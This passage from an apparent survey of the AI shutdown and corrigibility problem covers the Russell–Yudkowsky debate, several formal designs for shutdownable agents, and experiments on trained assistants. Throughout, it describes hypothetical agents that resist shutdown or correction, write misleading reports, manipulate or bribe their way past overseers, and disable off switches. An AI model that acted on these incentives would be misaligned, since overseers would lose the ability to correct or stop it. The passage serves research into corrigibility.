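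The robot also has a reason to resist changes to its prior, because a different prior would lead it to a goal other than T. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) argues more generally that changing an agent's goal is equivalent to shutting it down and replacing it with a different agent.

Yudkowsky still thinks some kind of uncertainty about goals is necessary, because an agent without it cannot represent the possibility that its programmers guessed wrong. But he doesn't think it is enough. When people try to shut it down, the agent would have to conclude that its reasoning will go wrong even after it has taken their reaction into account. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Some nonstandard decision theories can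 represent the man's situation, but Yudkowsky is not sure any of them would help with shutdown.

### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange in 2022

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the argument to general readers in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and published comments from Russell and Yudkowsky. In Alexander's version, an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, kills everybody and makes red paperclips.

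Russell objected that this AI is completely certain of something false. It could reach that state only if its designers gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other goal has probability zero. In his view, the example just repeats the point that an agent with a fixed goal will resist shutdown. The robot he proposes starts with a weak prior and converges gradually. As long as it may still learn more, it acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing.

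Yudkowsky answered that a robot can stop exploring long before it is certain. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, or when gathering that evidence would lose more value than it would gain. After a month, Harriet's robot is 99 percent sure of her wish. Watching for a second month would lose another 0.01 and could gain at most 0.01, so the robot has no reason to continue. Yudkowsky added that the robot can foresee this point and will defend itself in advance.

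Russell also questioned whether the observing does any harm. In MIRI's example, the robot would have to announce a plan to do nothing and keep observing. He sees no problem with this if it is guaranteed to be harmless. If it isn't, for instance because the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot cannot be sure people would allow it, so the original argument for asking applies again.

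This is a good answer if the robot will only ever observe. But Harriet's robot guards the switch so that it can plant the field later, and she needs to be able to stop the planting. Russell's robot would ask her again before it ploughed if it still took the possibility of a disaster seriously. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a thousand to an unlisted wish that would make ploughing a loss of 100 for her, and expects her to reject one good plan in ten. Asking then prevents an expected loss of about 0.1 and loses about 0.04 through good plans that she rejects by mistake. The robot therefore asks, and it doesn't plough if she refuses.

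The robot might still not let her switch it off, because it estimates that it could do better by leaving the field alone for now and finding out why she refused. It will reach the right answer only if it can consider that she might care about the orchids and can recognise the evidence that she does.

Russell and Alexander also discussed goals that are nearly right. Russell supposed that the prior rules out the true utility function but includes one that differs from it by 0.1 percent, meaning that people would get at least 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had. He thought this would probably still be far better than anything they could achieve without the robot. Alexander had written that even an AI with a goal 0.1 percent off would refuse to let people turn it off. Both can be right, because a robot can be very useful and still resist correction.

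Russell's figure measures how much value people lose, which may be very different from how much of the goal the designers got wrong. A robot could be right about 99 of Harriet's 100 wishes for the field and still plough up the orchids because it didn't know about the last one. Yudkowsky expects serious losses. He wrote that MIRI was concerned that any learning rule people know how to state would lead the robot to a goal far from human values, and that maximising this goal would destroy everything people care about.

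Alexander had also suggested that learning human values only replaces the original problem with that of getting the learning rule right. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can guess the answer, but writing an algorithm to find it and proving the algorithm correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he didn't think anyone knew such a rule. Even a perfect rule would produce what he calls a *sovereign*, an AI that pursues the right goal without needing human correction. If the programmers left out a line of the code, the resulting system would not let them add it later.

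They also disagreed about how engineers could build a robot that follows such a rule. Alexander had written that nobody knows where to put uncertainty about goals in a system trained by deep learning. Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly, and pointed out that the game-playing program AlphaZero already uses traditional search. Yudkowsky accepted that such systems can pursue simple goals in well-defined artificial environments, but said nobody knows how to direct one at actual paperclips rather than at a webcam image that looks right.

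Alexander thought the answer depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct, and he did not take a side.

### Vendrov's reply and Christiano's answer

Ivan Vendrov defended goal uncertainty by separating the bad prior in Arbital's example from the rest of the argument. The AI in that example gives the humans' true utility function a probability of zero, which any supporter of the approach would try to avoid. Vendrov therefore assumed that the AI gave the true function some probability, and asked whether it was right to think a shutdown would be bad for people. He argued that people have no reason to complain if the AI is right, and that if it is wrong, a more capable AI should make fewer such mistakes.

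Vendrov discussed two ways in which a capable AI could still be mistaken. The first is a bug in its source code, which would threaten almost any approach to alignment. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* also accepts that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly, but adds that some are more fragile than others. Vendrov took the second possibility more seriously, which is that developers may select systems for their ability to get things done and neglect the accuracy of the systems' beliefs, because accuracy takes resources and developers have competitors. In his view, fully updated deference is a combination of a bad prior and the resources needed to stay calibrated.

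The field example supports the first half of this analysis. When Harriet's wish was on the list, the robot that resisted shutdown gave her 0.98 instead of 0.6, and the harm began only when her wish was missing. But the robot that ploughed up the orchids had made no error within its own model, so greater intelligence alone would not have corrected it.

Vendrov thinks it is easy to describe a sufficiently broad prior in the abstract. The *Solomonoff prior*, for example, gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. He concedes that a robot that reasoned with such a prior might be intractably difficult to build. Besides a broad prior over possible goals, the robot needs a model of how Harriet's goals affect her behaviour. It must know how likely she would be to kneel in the grass if she wanted a meadow, and how likely if she wanted to protect the orchids. Without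 such a model, it cannot apply Bayes' rule to what it sees.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Vendrov had set aside the problem that many people hoped corrigibility would let them avoid. These people expect to get the prior wrong, or think that behaviour will not provide enough evidence to identify human values, and they want a system that people can still correct even then. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty about goals does not keep a system correctable in this way. Designers would still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence.

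Vendrov largely agreed and thought the remaining difference might be about how to teach the subject. He would rather show people directly why human values are hard to learn than tell them that assistance games violate corrigibility, a concept that doesn't fit easily into that framework.

### Can anyone write a prior that ends near human values?

Both sides can accept that a robot may be right or wrong to refuse a shutdown, depending on how good its prior is. They disagree about whether anyone can write a prior and a model of how people act on their values that together would bring the robot's final estimate close enough to those values. Russell acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the proof that an assistance-game robot benefits people depends on assumptions about which reward functions its prior includes and how the prior is biased.

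Christiano explained why he thinks this is hard in an Arbital essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines that researchers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. He thinks the problem remains wide open even with these advantages. A perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an AI imitate her. To do better than she does, the AI needs information about which of her actions are mistakes, which the table doesn't include.

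If Harriet always books the cheaper hotel, for example, she may care more about money than comfort, or she may care about comfort and consistently underestimate how much a bad bed will bother her. Both explanations predict the same bookings, so watching more bookings will not help the robot choose between them. It needs some assumption about what mistakes people make. Christiano expects simple assumptions to work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

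Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans used a small simulation to show how a wrong assumption can make a learner more confident of a false conclusion as evidence accumulates. Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last one. One learner assumes that she acts rationally apart from random noise. After six days, it is very confident that finishing the paper matters less to her than avoiding the work. Another learner allows for *hyperbolic discounting*, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards, and never becomes confident of this. When Alice finally does the work, the first learner's estimate returns roughly to where it began, because it now attributes all her behavior to noise. A robot that acted on this learner's estimate on the sixth day might have cancelled a paper she cared about.

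They also describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions 99 percent of the time, so a learner trained only to predict behaviour may select it over a model that represents her goal correctly but contains small errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* makes a similar criticism of the field's most common models of behaviour, including the noisily rational human in the off-switch paper. Real people are much more complicated than these models, so the models may produce systematic errors with real data.

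This evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that a robot can learn all it can and still be wrong, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that the result would destroy everything people value. People's behaviour gives abundant evidence that they want to stay alive, and Christiano himself thinks that realistic uncertainty about human wishes is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone. Thorstad points out that an existential catastrophe would also frustrate many goals an agent might have. But an AI that learned the obvious facts about people could still be wrong about less obvious ones and might resist correction on those.

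How soon this would become a problem depends on what the robot can do. Harriet's robot prefers watching to shutting down only if it can identify her wish with more than 61 percent reliability. Arbital also allows that an AI might not resist if it would lose more in a fight with people than it could gain by getting its way. Harriet's robot would gain 0.38. The robot may also depend on her for facts about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knew her utility function exactly could still choose a disastrous plan because it lacked a key fact that she knew.

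After talking with Russell, Christiano understood him to believe that research on human cognition could keep pace with AI, so that designers would always have a good enough prior for the systems they were building. Christiano found it mostly plausible that this could hold for a brief period, or if AI systems themselves did much of the research. Benavoli and colleagues leave open whether designers can use what they know about human preferences to write priors that favour deferring, and what happens when the human and the robot interact repeatedly in their version of the off-switch game.

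## Proofs that some designs do meet the desiderata

Soares and colleagues left the shutdown problem open in 2015. Later researchers have published designs and proved that these meet some or all of the five desiderata. The desiderata require an agent to shut down when the button is pressed, not to prevent or cause a press, to build only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise to do its normal work. The proofs differ mainly in their assumptions.

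### Two repairs of utility indifference

The indifferent agent of 2015 left the halt feature out of its cranes, and it gained by building an arm that pressed the button after bad news. Jessica Taylor proposed a repair in 2016, which Carey and Everitt analyse under the name *causal indifference*. The agent imagines that something outside its influence sets the button, first to unpressed and then to pressed, and maximises the sum of two expected values:

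E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

An event marked with *do* has no causes inside the model, so the agent cannot influence it or treat it as evidence. The construction project from the earlier example scores 99.9 + 0 with the halt feature and 100 − 1,000,000 without it, so the agent includes the feature. The arm also no longer helps, because if an outside force keeps the button unpressed, the coin lands heads half the time and the expected value is 5 whether or not the arm exists.

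Carey and Everitt proved that a causally indifferent agent obeys shutdown orders if U_S carries a large enough penalty for anything that keeps running. The proof requires that at least one obedient course of action exist, which is a much weaker condition than utility indifference needs. It also assumes that the agent's best plan leaves the human able to give the right orders and makes a shutdown harmless to her. In the earlier case where manipulating the human raised the agent's ordinary reward, the causally indifferent agent manipulates her too.

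A drawback of the penalty is how large it must be: more than twice the task's maximum value, divided by the smallest chance of a failed shutdown under any disobedient plan. If the project is worth 100 and one type of crane fails to stop once in a thousand times, the penalty must be above 200,000. The agent then values removing that small risk at 200 or more, at least twice the value of the whole project. Soares and colleagues had left open how much effort an agent should spend on staying shutdownable, and here the size of the penalty determines it.

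*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) kept the idea of compensation but changed when the agent calculates it. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the value it could still have achieved under its normal goal, minus the value it can achieve under the new one. In the coin example, the arm presses the button only after tails, when it can achieve no more value under its normal goal. The compensation is then 0, so the arm gains nothing.

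Holtman illustrated the design with a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. Without a correction, the agent gives up some production to lobby for a later press. The lobbying stops if the reward for electric cars after the press is set to exactly 2, but at 1.5 the agent lobbies for a later press and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The warehouse robot behaved similarly when its reward for shutdown was wrong. With the calculated compensation, the agent does not lobby at any level of political influence that Holtman reports.

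Holtman's model also places the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent could change it. Soares and colleagues had kept it outside, and Holtman attributes part of their negative result to that choice. Holtman shows that the agent's usual incentive to preserve its goal also protects the part of the reward function that governs its behaviour after the shutdown button is pressed.

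With one further correction, Holtman proved that the agent meets all five desiderata in a large class of "non-hostile" worlds. The proofs apply to an agent that predicts its world perfectly and loses something by pressing or disabling the button. In a hostile world, somebody may offer the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the compensation. It refuses four cars but accepts six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the necessary bribe to 5,006 cars, but a very large penalty would make the agent easy to blackmail and lead it to devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely accidents such as meteorite strikes. Holtman later described an agent that satisfied every stated desideratum but was still less corrigible than people would want.

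### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's theorems showed that an agent with complete preferences will usually prefer either longer or shorter trajectories, where a trajectory is the whole course of the agent's operation. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). For example, such an agent might prefer a long trajectory in which it discovers five facts to an equally long one in which it discovers four, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

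Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the fact-finding agent were indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two, adding a third fact to the latter would make it prefer the long life. A POST agent would still have no preference, so the argument that indifference can hold for only a few pairs of lives does not apply to it.

POST alone does not determine how the agent should choose when it is unsure how long it will run. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply *Neutrality+*, under which the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each lifespan is. In effect, the agent compares its options separately for each lifespan and gives the lifespans fixed weights.

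Suppose an agent will discover 3 facts if people shut it down early and 9 if they don't, and the chance of an early shutdown is 50 percent. It can lower this chance to 10 percent by interfering with the shutdown button, but it will then discover one fewer fact in either case. An ordinary maximiser interferes because it expects 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4 facts if it does and 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 9 = 6 if it doesn't. The neutral agent considers only that interfering lowers the number of facts from 3 to 2 in a short life and from 9 to 8 in a long one, so it leaves the button alone, whatever weights it gives the two lengths. This result doesn't depend on the agent having the right goal. It would also hold if the agent were collecting paperclips.

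The fixed weights can also mislead the agent. If it chooses the arm that presses the button on tails, a long life guarantees that the coin landed heads, and a short life guarantees tails. If the agent gives the long life a weight of 0.8, this arm raises its score from 5 to 8. Thornley responds to such problems by arguing that a neutral agent will not give anything up to hide what it is doing, so people should find it easy to notice and stop. He similarly argues that copies of the agent would also be neutral, and that making a non-neutral successor would probably require a training process that the agent would struggle to control. These arguments are about what is likely, so desideratum 4 has weaker support than desiderata 2 and 3.

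Thorstad objects that the design makes agents give up rewards they could have collected. In his example, an agent has two steps to collect two coins on a small grid, or five if it first moves onto a button that extends the run. An ordinary agent extends the run and collects both coins. Agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to satisfy POST choose at random between the two lengths, so they often miss a coin. They would choose the longer run no more often even if it offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares them to a man who refuses to pay his taxes because he would be better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

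Some of this loss is intended, because an agent that will make sacrifices to extend its run may also make them to stop people from ending it. The size of the remaining loss depends on what counts as the end of a run. If a flat battery counts, a neutral warehouse robot has no reason to interrupt its work to recharge. If only a human order counts, the robot recharges, because its run would continue after the battery went flat and it would achieve very little. But Thorstad's objection still applies wherever the agent could do far more good by legitimately getting people to let it run for longer.

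### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson raised a different objection to Thornley's proposal in *Corrigibility Transformation* (October 2025, revised August 2026). A POST agent treats even a tiny chance of continuing to run after a shutdown order as if it were guaranteed, so it might keep preparing for a future that will almost certainly not happen. Hudson wanted a method that works on nearly any goal and does not reduce performance.

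The method first gives the agent two versions of every action, one that accepts any correction sent through an official channel and one that refuses it. Because refusing uses no resources, the agent has no reason to use any on deceiving people or disabling a button. The designers then replace the agent's reward. When the agent picks an action, it immediately receives the total value its original goal would be expected to yield if the agent refused all corrections during that action. It receives this amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

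The table applies this to the warehouse robot from the 2015 model. A shutdown is worth 0, the bonus is 1, and the chances of a press are again 50, 10 and 90 percent.

| Action | Original goal, refusing | Original goal, accepting | New reward, refusing | New reward, accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 100 | 50 | 100 | 101 |
| Write the misleading report | 90 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| Stage the accident | 90 | 9 | 90 | 91 |

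Under the original goal, the robot works honestly but refuses to shut down. If it could not refuse, it would write the misleading report. Under the new reward, it works honestly and accepts shutdown.

The new agent is *myopic*, meaning it optimizes only the reward for its present choice. It can still act with foresight because that reward is a forecast of long-term value. Since the reward arrives before the action takes effect, the agent gains nothing by tampering with its goal or the way it is evaluated.

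Hudson proved that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first correction arrives, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. No other corrigible goal does better. The theorem excludes goals that make the agent directly value which goal it has. The performance result also requires that an action have the same effects in the world whichever goal the agent is pursuing. The original goal can be badly wrong in other respects, so this method suits the purpose of a shutdown button better than one that first needs the right goal.

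The transformation covers the first three desiderata and the fifth. For the fourth, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that would not accept corrections, and proves that it works if the designers already know which actions create such agents, which is a large assumption. The agent building cranes forecasts 100 without the halt feature and 99.9 with it, so it leaves the feature out unless the designers have listed leaving it out as an action to penalize. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that the method gives it no reason to avoid blocking corrections when blocking them has no downside for the agent.

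In a complex system, a neural network would also have to learn the forecast. Hudson suggests letting the "accept" version of an action sometimes refuse during training, so that the network is trained on what follows a refusal. The transformation also does not include keeping people well informed. Hudson suggests including this in the original goal, but the designers then have to specify that part correctly.

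### What the combined designs take from each side

The designs so far require the agent to accept a shutdown order whatever the reason. In an assistance game, the order matters because it reflects something the human knows about her own interests. Three groups of researchers have tried to combine the two ideas.

| Work | From the desiderata tradition | From the assistance-game tradition | What makes the agent obey |
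|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and Everitt | Orders must reach everything the agent has built | The human has her own utility, which the agent may not know | A constraint on the agent's choices |
| Nayebi | The five desiderata | Human and robot have different information, and the robot can wait for approval | A fixed reward for waiting |
| Benavoli and colleagues | Compliance comes before the task | The robot learns from the human's preferences | A separate, higher level of utility |

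### Carey and Everitt's definition of human control

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: if the human orders a shutdown, the agent and everything it has built shut down. This must hold even for orders she would not normally give.
- *Vigilance*: the agent's behaviour leaves her in a position to order a shutdown whenever she would expect to be worse off letting it continue.
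- *Caution*: the agent acts so that shutting it down would not have negative expected utility for her.

Such an agent never makes the human worse off on average than she would be under a neutral outcome worth 0. When continuing would be worse for her than a shutdown, she orders a shutdown and the agent shuts down. In all other cases continuing is at least as good, so her expected utility is at least that of a shutdown, which is at least 0 because the agent is cautious.

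The third condition is needed because a robot can obey a human who judges correctly and still avoid a refusal by making her depend on it. Suppose Harriet's robot cancels her existing hotel booking before it proposes a new one. She may dislike the new hotel, but she approves it because refusing would leave her with nowhere to sleep.

Carey and Everitt contrast this with *shutdown alignment*, under which the agent shuts down whenever that would be better for the human, whether or not she orders it. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates a user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. The chatbot is shutdown aligned because it stops at the right times, but the user has no control over it. If she only wants to be obeyed, the chatbot gives her a utility of −1, while a shutdown would give her 0.

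They then asked what would happen if the human's values and behaviour changed. An agent is *non-obstructive* over a given set of such changes if, after any of them, the human still does at least as well with the agent as she would by shutting it down. They proved that an agent is non-obstructive over all changes that leave her vigilant if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. An aligned agent that doesn't obey can lack this property, which gives a precise reason for wanting obedience even from a system that already seems to know what people want.

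The framework also shows when assistance games provide control. If an agent is cautious, able to shut itself down and still uncertain about the human's values, its only way to stop at the right times may be to let her judge and follow her order. Its uncertainty then leads it to obey, as in the Berkeley theorem. If the agent knows her values, Carey and Everitt can prove only that it will be aligned, and their proof assumes that it also knows everything she observes and that she never orders an unnecessary shutdown. The dispute over fully updated deference is about this change from being uncertain of her values to knowing them.

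An error in the agent's model of the human can make the agent harmful even earlier. In another example, the agent must provide whichever of three things a human wants. The agent can manipulate her, which distorts her answer but brings a small additional benefit. An assistance-game agent that believes it knows how manipulation distorts her answer will manipulate her and correct for the distortion. If it is wrong about the distortion, her expected utility is −2/3. An agent that did not manipulate her and did as she asked would give her 2/3 under either model.

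Carey and Everitt propose obtaining an instructable agent by maximising an ordinary reward subject to the three conditions as constraints. If any policy satisfies the constraints, this method will find one that does. The reward can be wrong, because the constraints limit what the agent may do in pursuit of it. But to check vigilance and caution, the designers need the human's true utility function, and if they had it, they could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this would not be a satisfactory solution to the original problem.

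Obedience doesn't require that knowledge, only a definition of shutdown. For the other two conditions, they suggest approximations, such as having AI systems debate a plan in front of the human, using interpretability tools to detect lies, and favouring actions with small or reversible effects. Existing methods may fall short because the definition requires vigilance with certainty. The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would still let it continue because the benefit outweighs the harm.

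### Nayebi's five ranked rewards

Nayebi starts from the game by Garber and colleagues in which the human and the robot each know things the other doesn't, and lets the robot send messages as well. The robot's reward is the weighted sum of five parts, with the largest weight on the first:

1. It gets +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. It loses reward if it changes the chance that the off switch works.
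3. It gets +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. It loses reward for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which serves as a measure of irreversible effects.
5. It gets the ordinary value of the task, which must stay within fixed limits.

The weights must be far enough apart that no gain lower on the list can outweigh a violation higher up. In Russell's hotel example, a booking is worth between −40 and 60, so its absolute value is at most 60. Suppose the smallest irreversible step scores −0.5 on the fourth part. Weights of 423, 243, 242, 241 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Booking without asking lowers the robot's score by 2 × 423 = 846. The most it could gain from the third, fourth and fifth parts together is 484 + 241 + 120 = 845, so it asks.

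Nayebi proved that in a single round the robot always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and only then maximises the value of the task. This holds whatever the two players know and however error-prone the human is. In Neth's version of the hotel example, the robot gained about 0.3 by booking without asking, whereas Nayebi's robot would lose 846.

The structure of the game comes from Berkeley, but the robot's reason for deferring does not. The robot waits because waiting earns a reward, and it would wait even if it were certain of the human's wishes. The proof therefore holds even when the task goal is wrong and when the robot's beliefs are fully updated. For the same reason, the robot would defer to the toddler in the self-driving car. In the file-deletion example of Garber and colleagues, always asking lowers the expected value from 1.75 to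 1 if the robot cannot tell the human which code it has.

Obedience of this kind doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proved that a corrigible robot can be harmful and that a beneficial one need not be corrigible. To show that the human benefits, he assumes that she is vigilant and that a shutdown does her no harm on average, two conditions he takes from Carey and Everitt. The robot doesn't need her true utility function, but the people using it have to make the judgements that the function would have covered.

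Designers would have to train networks to estimate the five parts, so Nayebi also gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation when the estimates are imperfect. With the weights above, the limit is about three times the sum of the planning error and four times the learning error. A learning error of 0.05 in the total reward therefore allows a violation probability of up to 60 percent. Wider gaps between the weights can lower the limit, but larger weights also magnify errors in the parts they multiply.

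Nayebi describes the parts as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error in any possible history. A network can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare situation, and such situations are among the main reasons for wanting an off switch.

The guarantee for several rounds is weak because it covers only robots that discount the future steeply. The robot must lose more from a violation now than it could gain in all later rounds. In the 2025 version, Nayebi therefore requires each safety margin to exceed 2M × γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. The margin that protects against irreversible steps is always smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the first three weights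 are larger. This margin can therefore meet the requirement only if 8γ / (1 − γ) is less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such a robot values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. Raising all the weights doesn't help, because M rises with them.

The result on human benefit over several rounds is even narrower because it tolerates no error. It could tolerate one only if the task were always worth more than the maximum Nayebi allows, which is impossible. The single-round theorem does not have this problem.

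Nayebi stipulates that any agent the robot creates inherits the same five parts and weights. The design therefore meets desideratum 4 through a rule about how agents are copied rather than through the robot's incentives. If an attacker rewrites the robot, no general procedure can decide whether the result will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, the unsolvable problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An auditor can still check behaviour over a limited number of steps.

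In a revised version for a workshop in January 2026, Nayebi changed how the robot measures its impact. Previously, the robot compared the world after its action with the world before it, so it could lose reward for changes that would have happened anyway. It now compares the world after its action with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Nayebi also suggests penalising the robot for changing the probability that somebody switches it off, and for changing its own values. The first penalty matters because a robot that says only true things can still influence whether somebody switches it off by choosing which true things to mention.

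### Putting the order on a level of its own

Benavoli and colleagues treat shutdown as a special kind of assistance game. The human sends the robot her preferences about the task and an instruction to shut down or stay on. The robot can leave things as they are, block a shutdown, cause one or defer to her. They require that the robot never block a shutdown she has ordered and never cause one she hasn't ordered. They also require her preferences about shutdown to be independent of her preferences about the task, so that the button works as an emergency stop whatever the robot is doing.

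The independence condition implies that utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. If the shutdown term is fixed, the robot always leans towards either shutting down or staying on, and it will break one of the rules when the task gives it enough reason to. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the robot can follow both rules only if the shutdown term depends on the instruction. For example, the robot could receive a bonus for following the human's instruction about shutdown.

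The bonus has to be larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If blocking a shutdown lets it complete one task worth 100, the bonus must be above 100, and for three such tasks it must be above 300. No fixed number is enough for an unlimited series of tasks. An infinite bonus would also fail, because infinity plus 5 is no better than infinity plus 3, so the robot could no longer choose between tasks.

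The proposed solution is a *lexicographic* utility, which ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. The robot first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and considers the task only if they tie. After a shutdown order, stopping might score (1, 0) and carrying on (0, 100). The robot would then stop, and would still stop if carrying on scored (0, 1,000,000). Such utilities are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of gains on the lower level can add up to one on the higher level.

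The method keeps more of the Berkeley approach than Nayebi's does. On the second level, the robot is still uncertain what the human wants and learns it from her preferences, so the earlier results about deference apply there. The first level is fixed, and Benavoli and colleagues recommend building it in because a robot that had to learn it might draw the wrong conclusion from its data. If the training examples left out the human's instruction, for instance, the robot would learn only whether people usually wanted a shutdown, and would apply that answer in every case.

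A human's error about the task therefore cannot override a shutdown order, though an error about the order itself could. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human makes mistakes only about the task, since the choice between stopping and continuing is simple enough for her to understand. That is reasonable for an adult watching a machine misbehave, but less so for the toddler or for anyone who cannot tell what the machine is doing. They also accept that their guarantee, like the original one, can fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world, as in the game by Garber and colleagues.

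Strict priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. If a rule against killing people took priority over all errands, a robot could never drive to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But if the robot's present actions affect its chance of being able to obey later, it would give up any amount of useful work for the slightest increase in that chance, which is the "at all costs" behaviour that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid.

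The model also begins after the human has decided what to order, so its proof doesn't cover attempts to influence her decision. Suppose the warehouse robot had this utility function and could act before she decided. It expects to obey her either way, so honest work and the misleading report tie on the first level. On the second level, honest work is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the misleading report is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the robot deceives her and then obeys whatever order she gives. To prevent this, designers would have to add something like the compensation in utility indifference or Nayebi's reward for telling the truth. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement the lexicographic utility in a working system.

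## Experiments with trained agents and language models

Most of the agents described so far are theoretical. Researchers have trained a few agents using ideas from each tradition, and others have tested whether commercial language models stop when told to.

### An assistant that has to work out what to build

Early experiments on assistance games had few possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac used two possible block structures, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) say in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work had fewer than twenty possible goals. Their own game has more than 10^400. In it, a human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Only the human can see the plan of the house, which is the game's θ. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each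 mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of training a neural network by trial and error. Early in training, the assistant placed most of its blocks incorrectly, so it learned to build almost nothing. It did slightly better when they rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building and placing the blocks itself.

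AssistanceZero separates guessing the human's goal from acting on that guess. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these estimates to plan.

The assistant also needed a simulated human to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how people build. One model, close to the noisily rational human of the off-switch paper, finished 96 percent of a house in five minutes, whereas real people finished 42 percent. It also predicted people's individual moves badly. The researchers chose a model that combines imitation of the recordings with planning.

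On houses not seen in training, the simulated human needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built 26 percent of the house. Two assistants trained by imitation, a method similar to that used for code-completion tools and the first stage of chatbot training, built less than 3 percent and saved about five actions. The comparison does not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later stage of chatbot training, because Laidlaw and colleagues thought it hard to apply to this game. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

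The assistant also treated corrections as evidence about the goal, as in the Berkeley model. When it had built the walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The experiment did not test shutdown, however. Players can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, so the human has no off switch and the assistant has nothing to disable. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant had learned a suitable prior. The experiment did not test whether it could help a person whose wish lay outside that prior, like Harriet's wish to leave her field alone.

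Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, came closer to the off-switch game. They trained two language models, one as the agent and one in the role of its human overseer, on simulated tasks with risky steps. The agent learned to ask at those steps, and the overseer learned to check. But the agent learned this from penalties that the designers had set, and it had no prior over what the human wanted. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does give a language-model assistant an explicit list of possible user intentions and a model of the user, but it addresses when to ask a clarifying question and again leaves out shutdown.

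### Agents trained to be neutral about how long they run

Thornley's proposal is easier to test on simple agents than most designs from the desiderata tradition, because it comes with a training method, a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tried it on agents that collect coins in a small grid. Each run ends after a fixed number of steps unless the agent moves onto a button that extends the run.

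The agent repeats the same grid many times, and a coin is worth less if the agent has often chosen that length of run before. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

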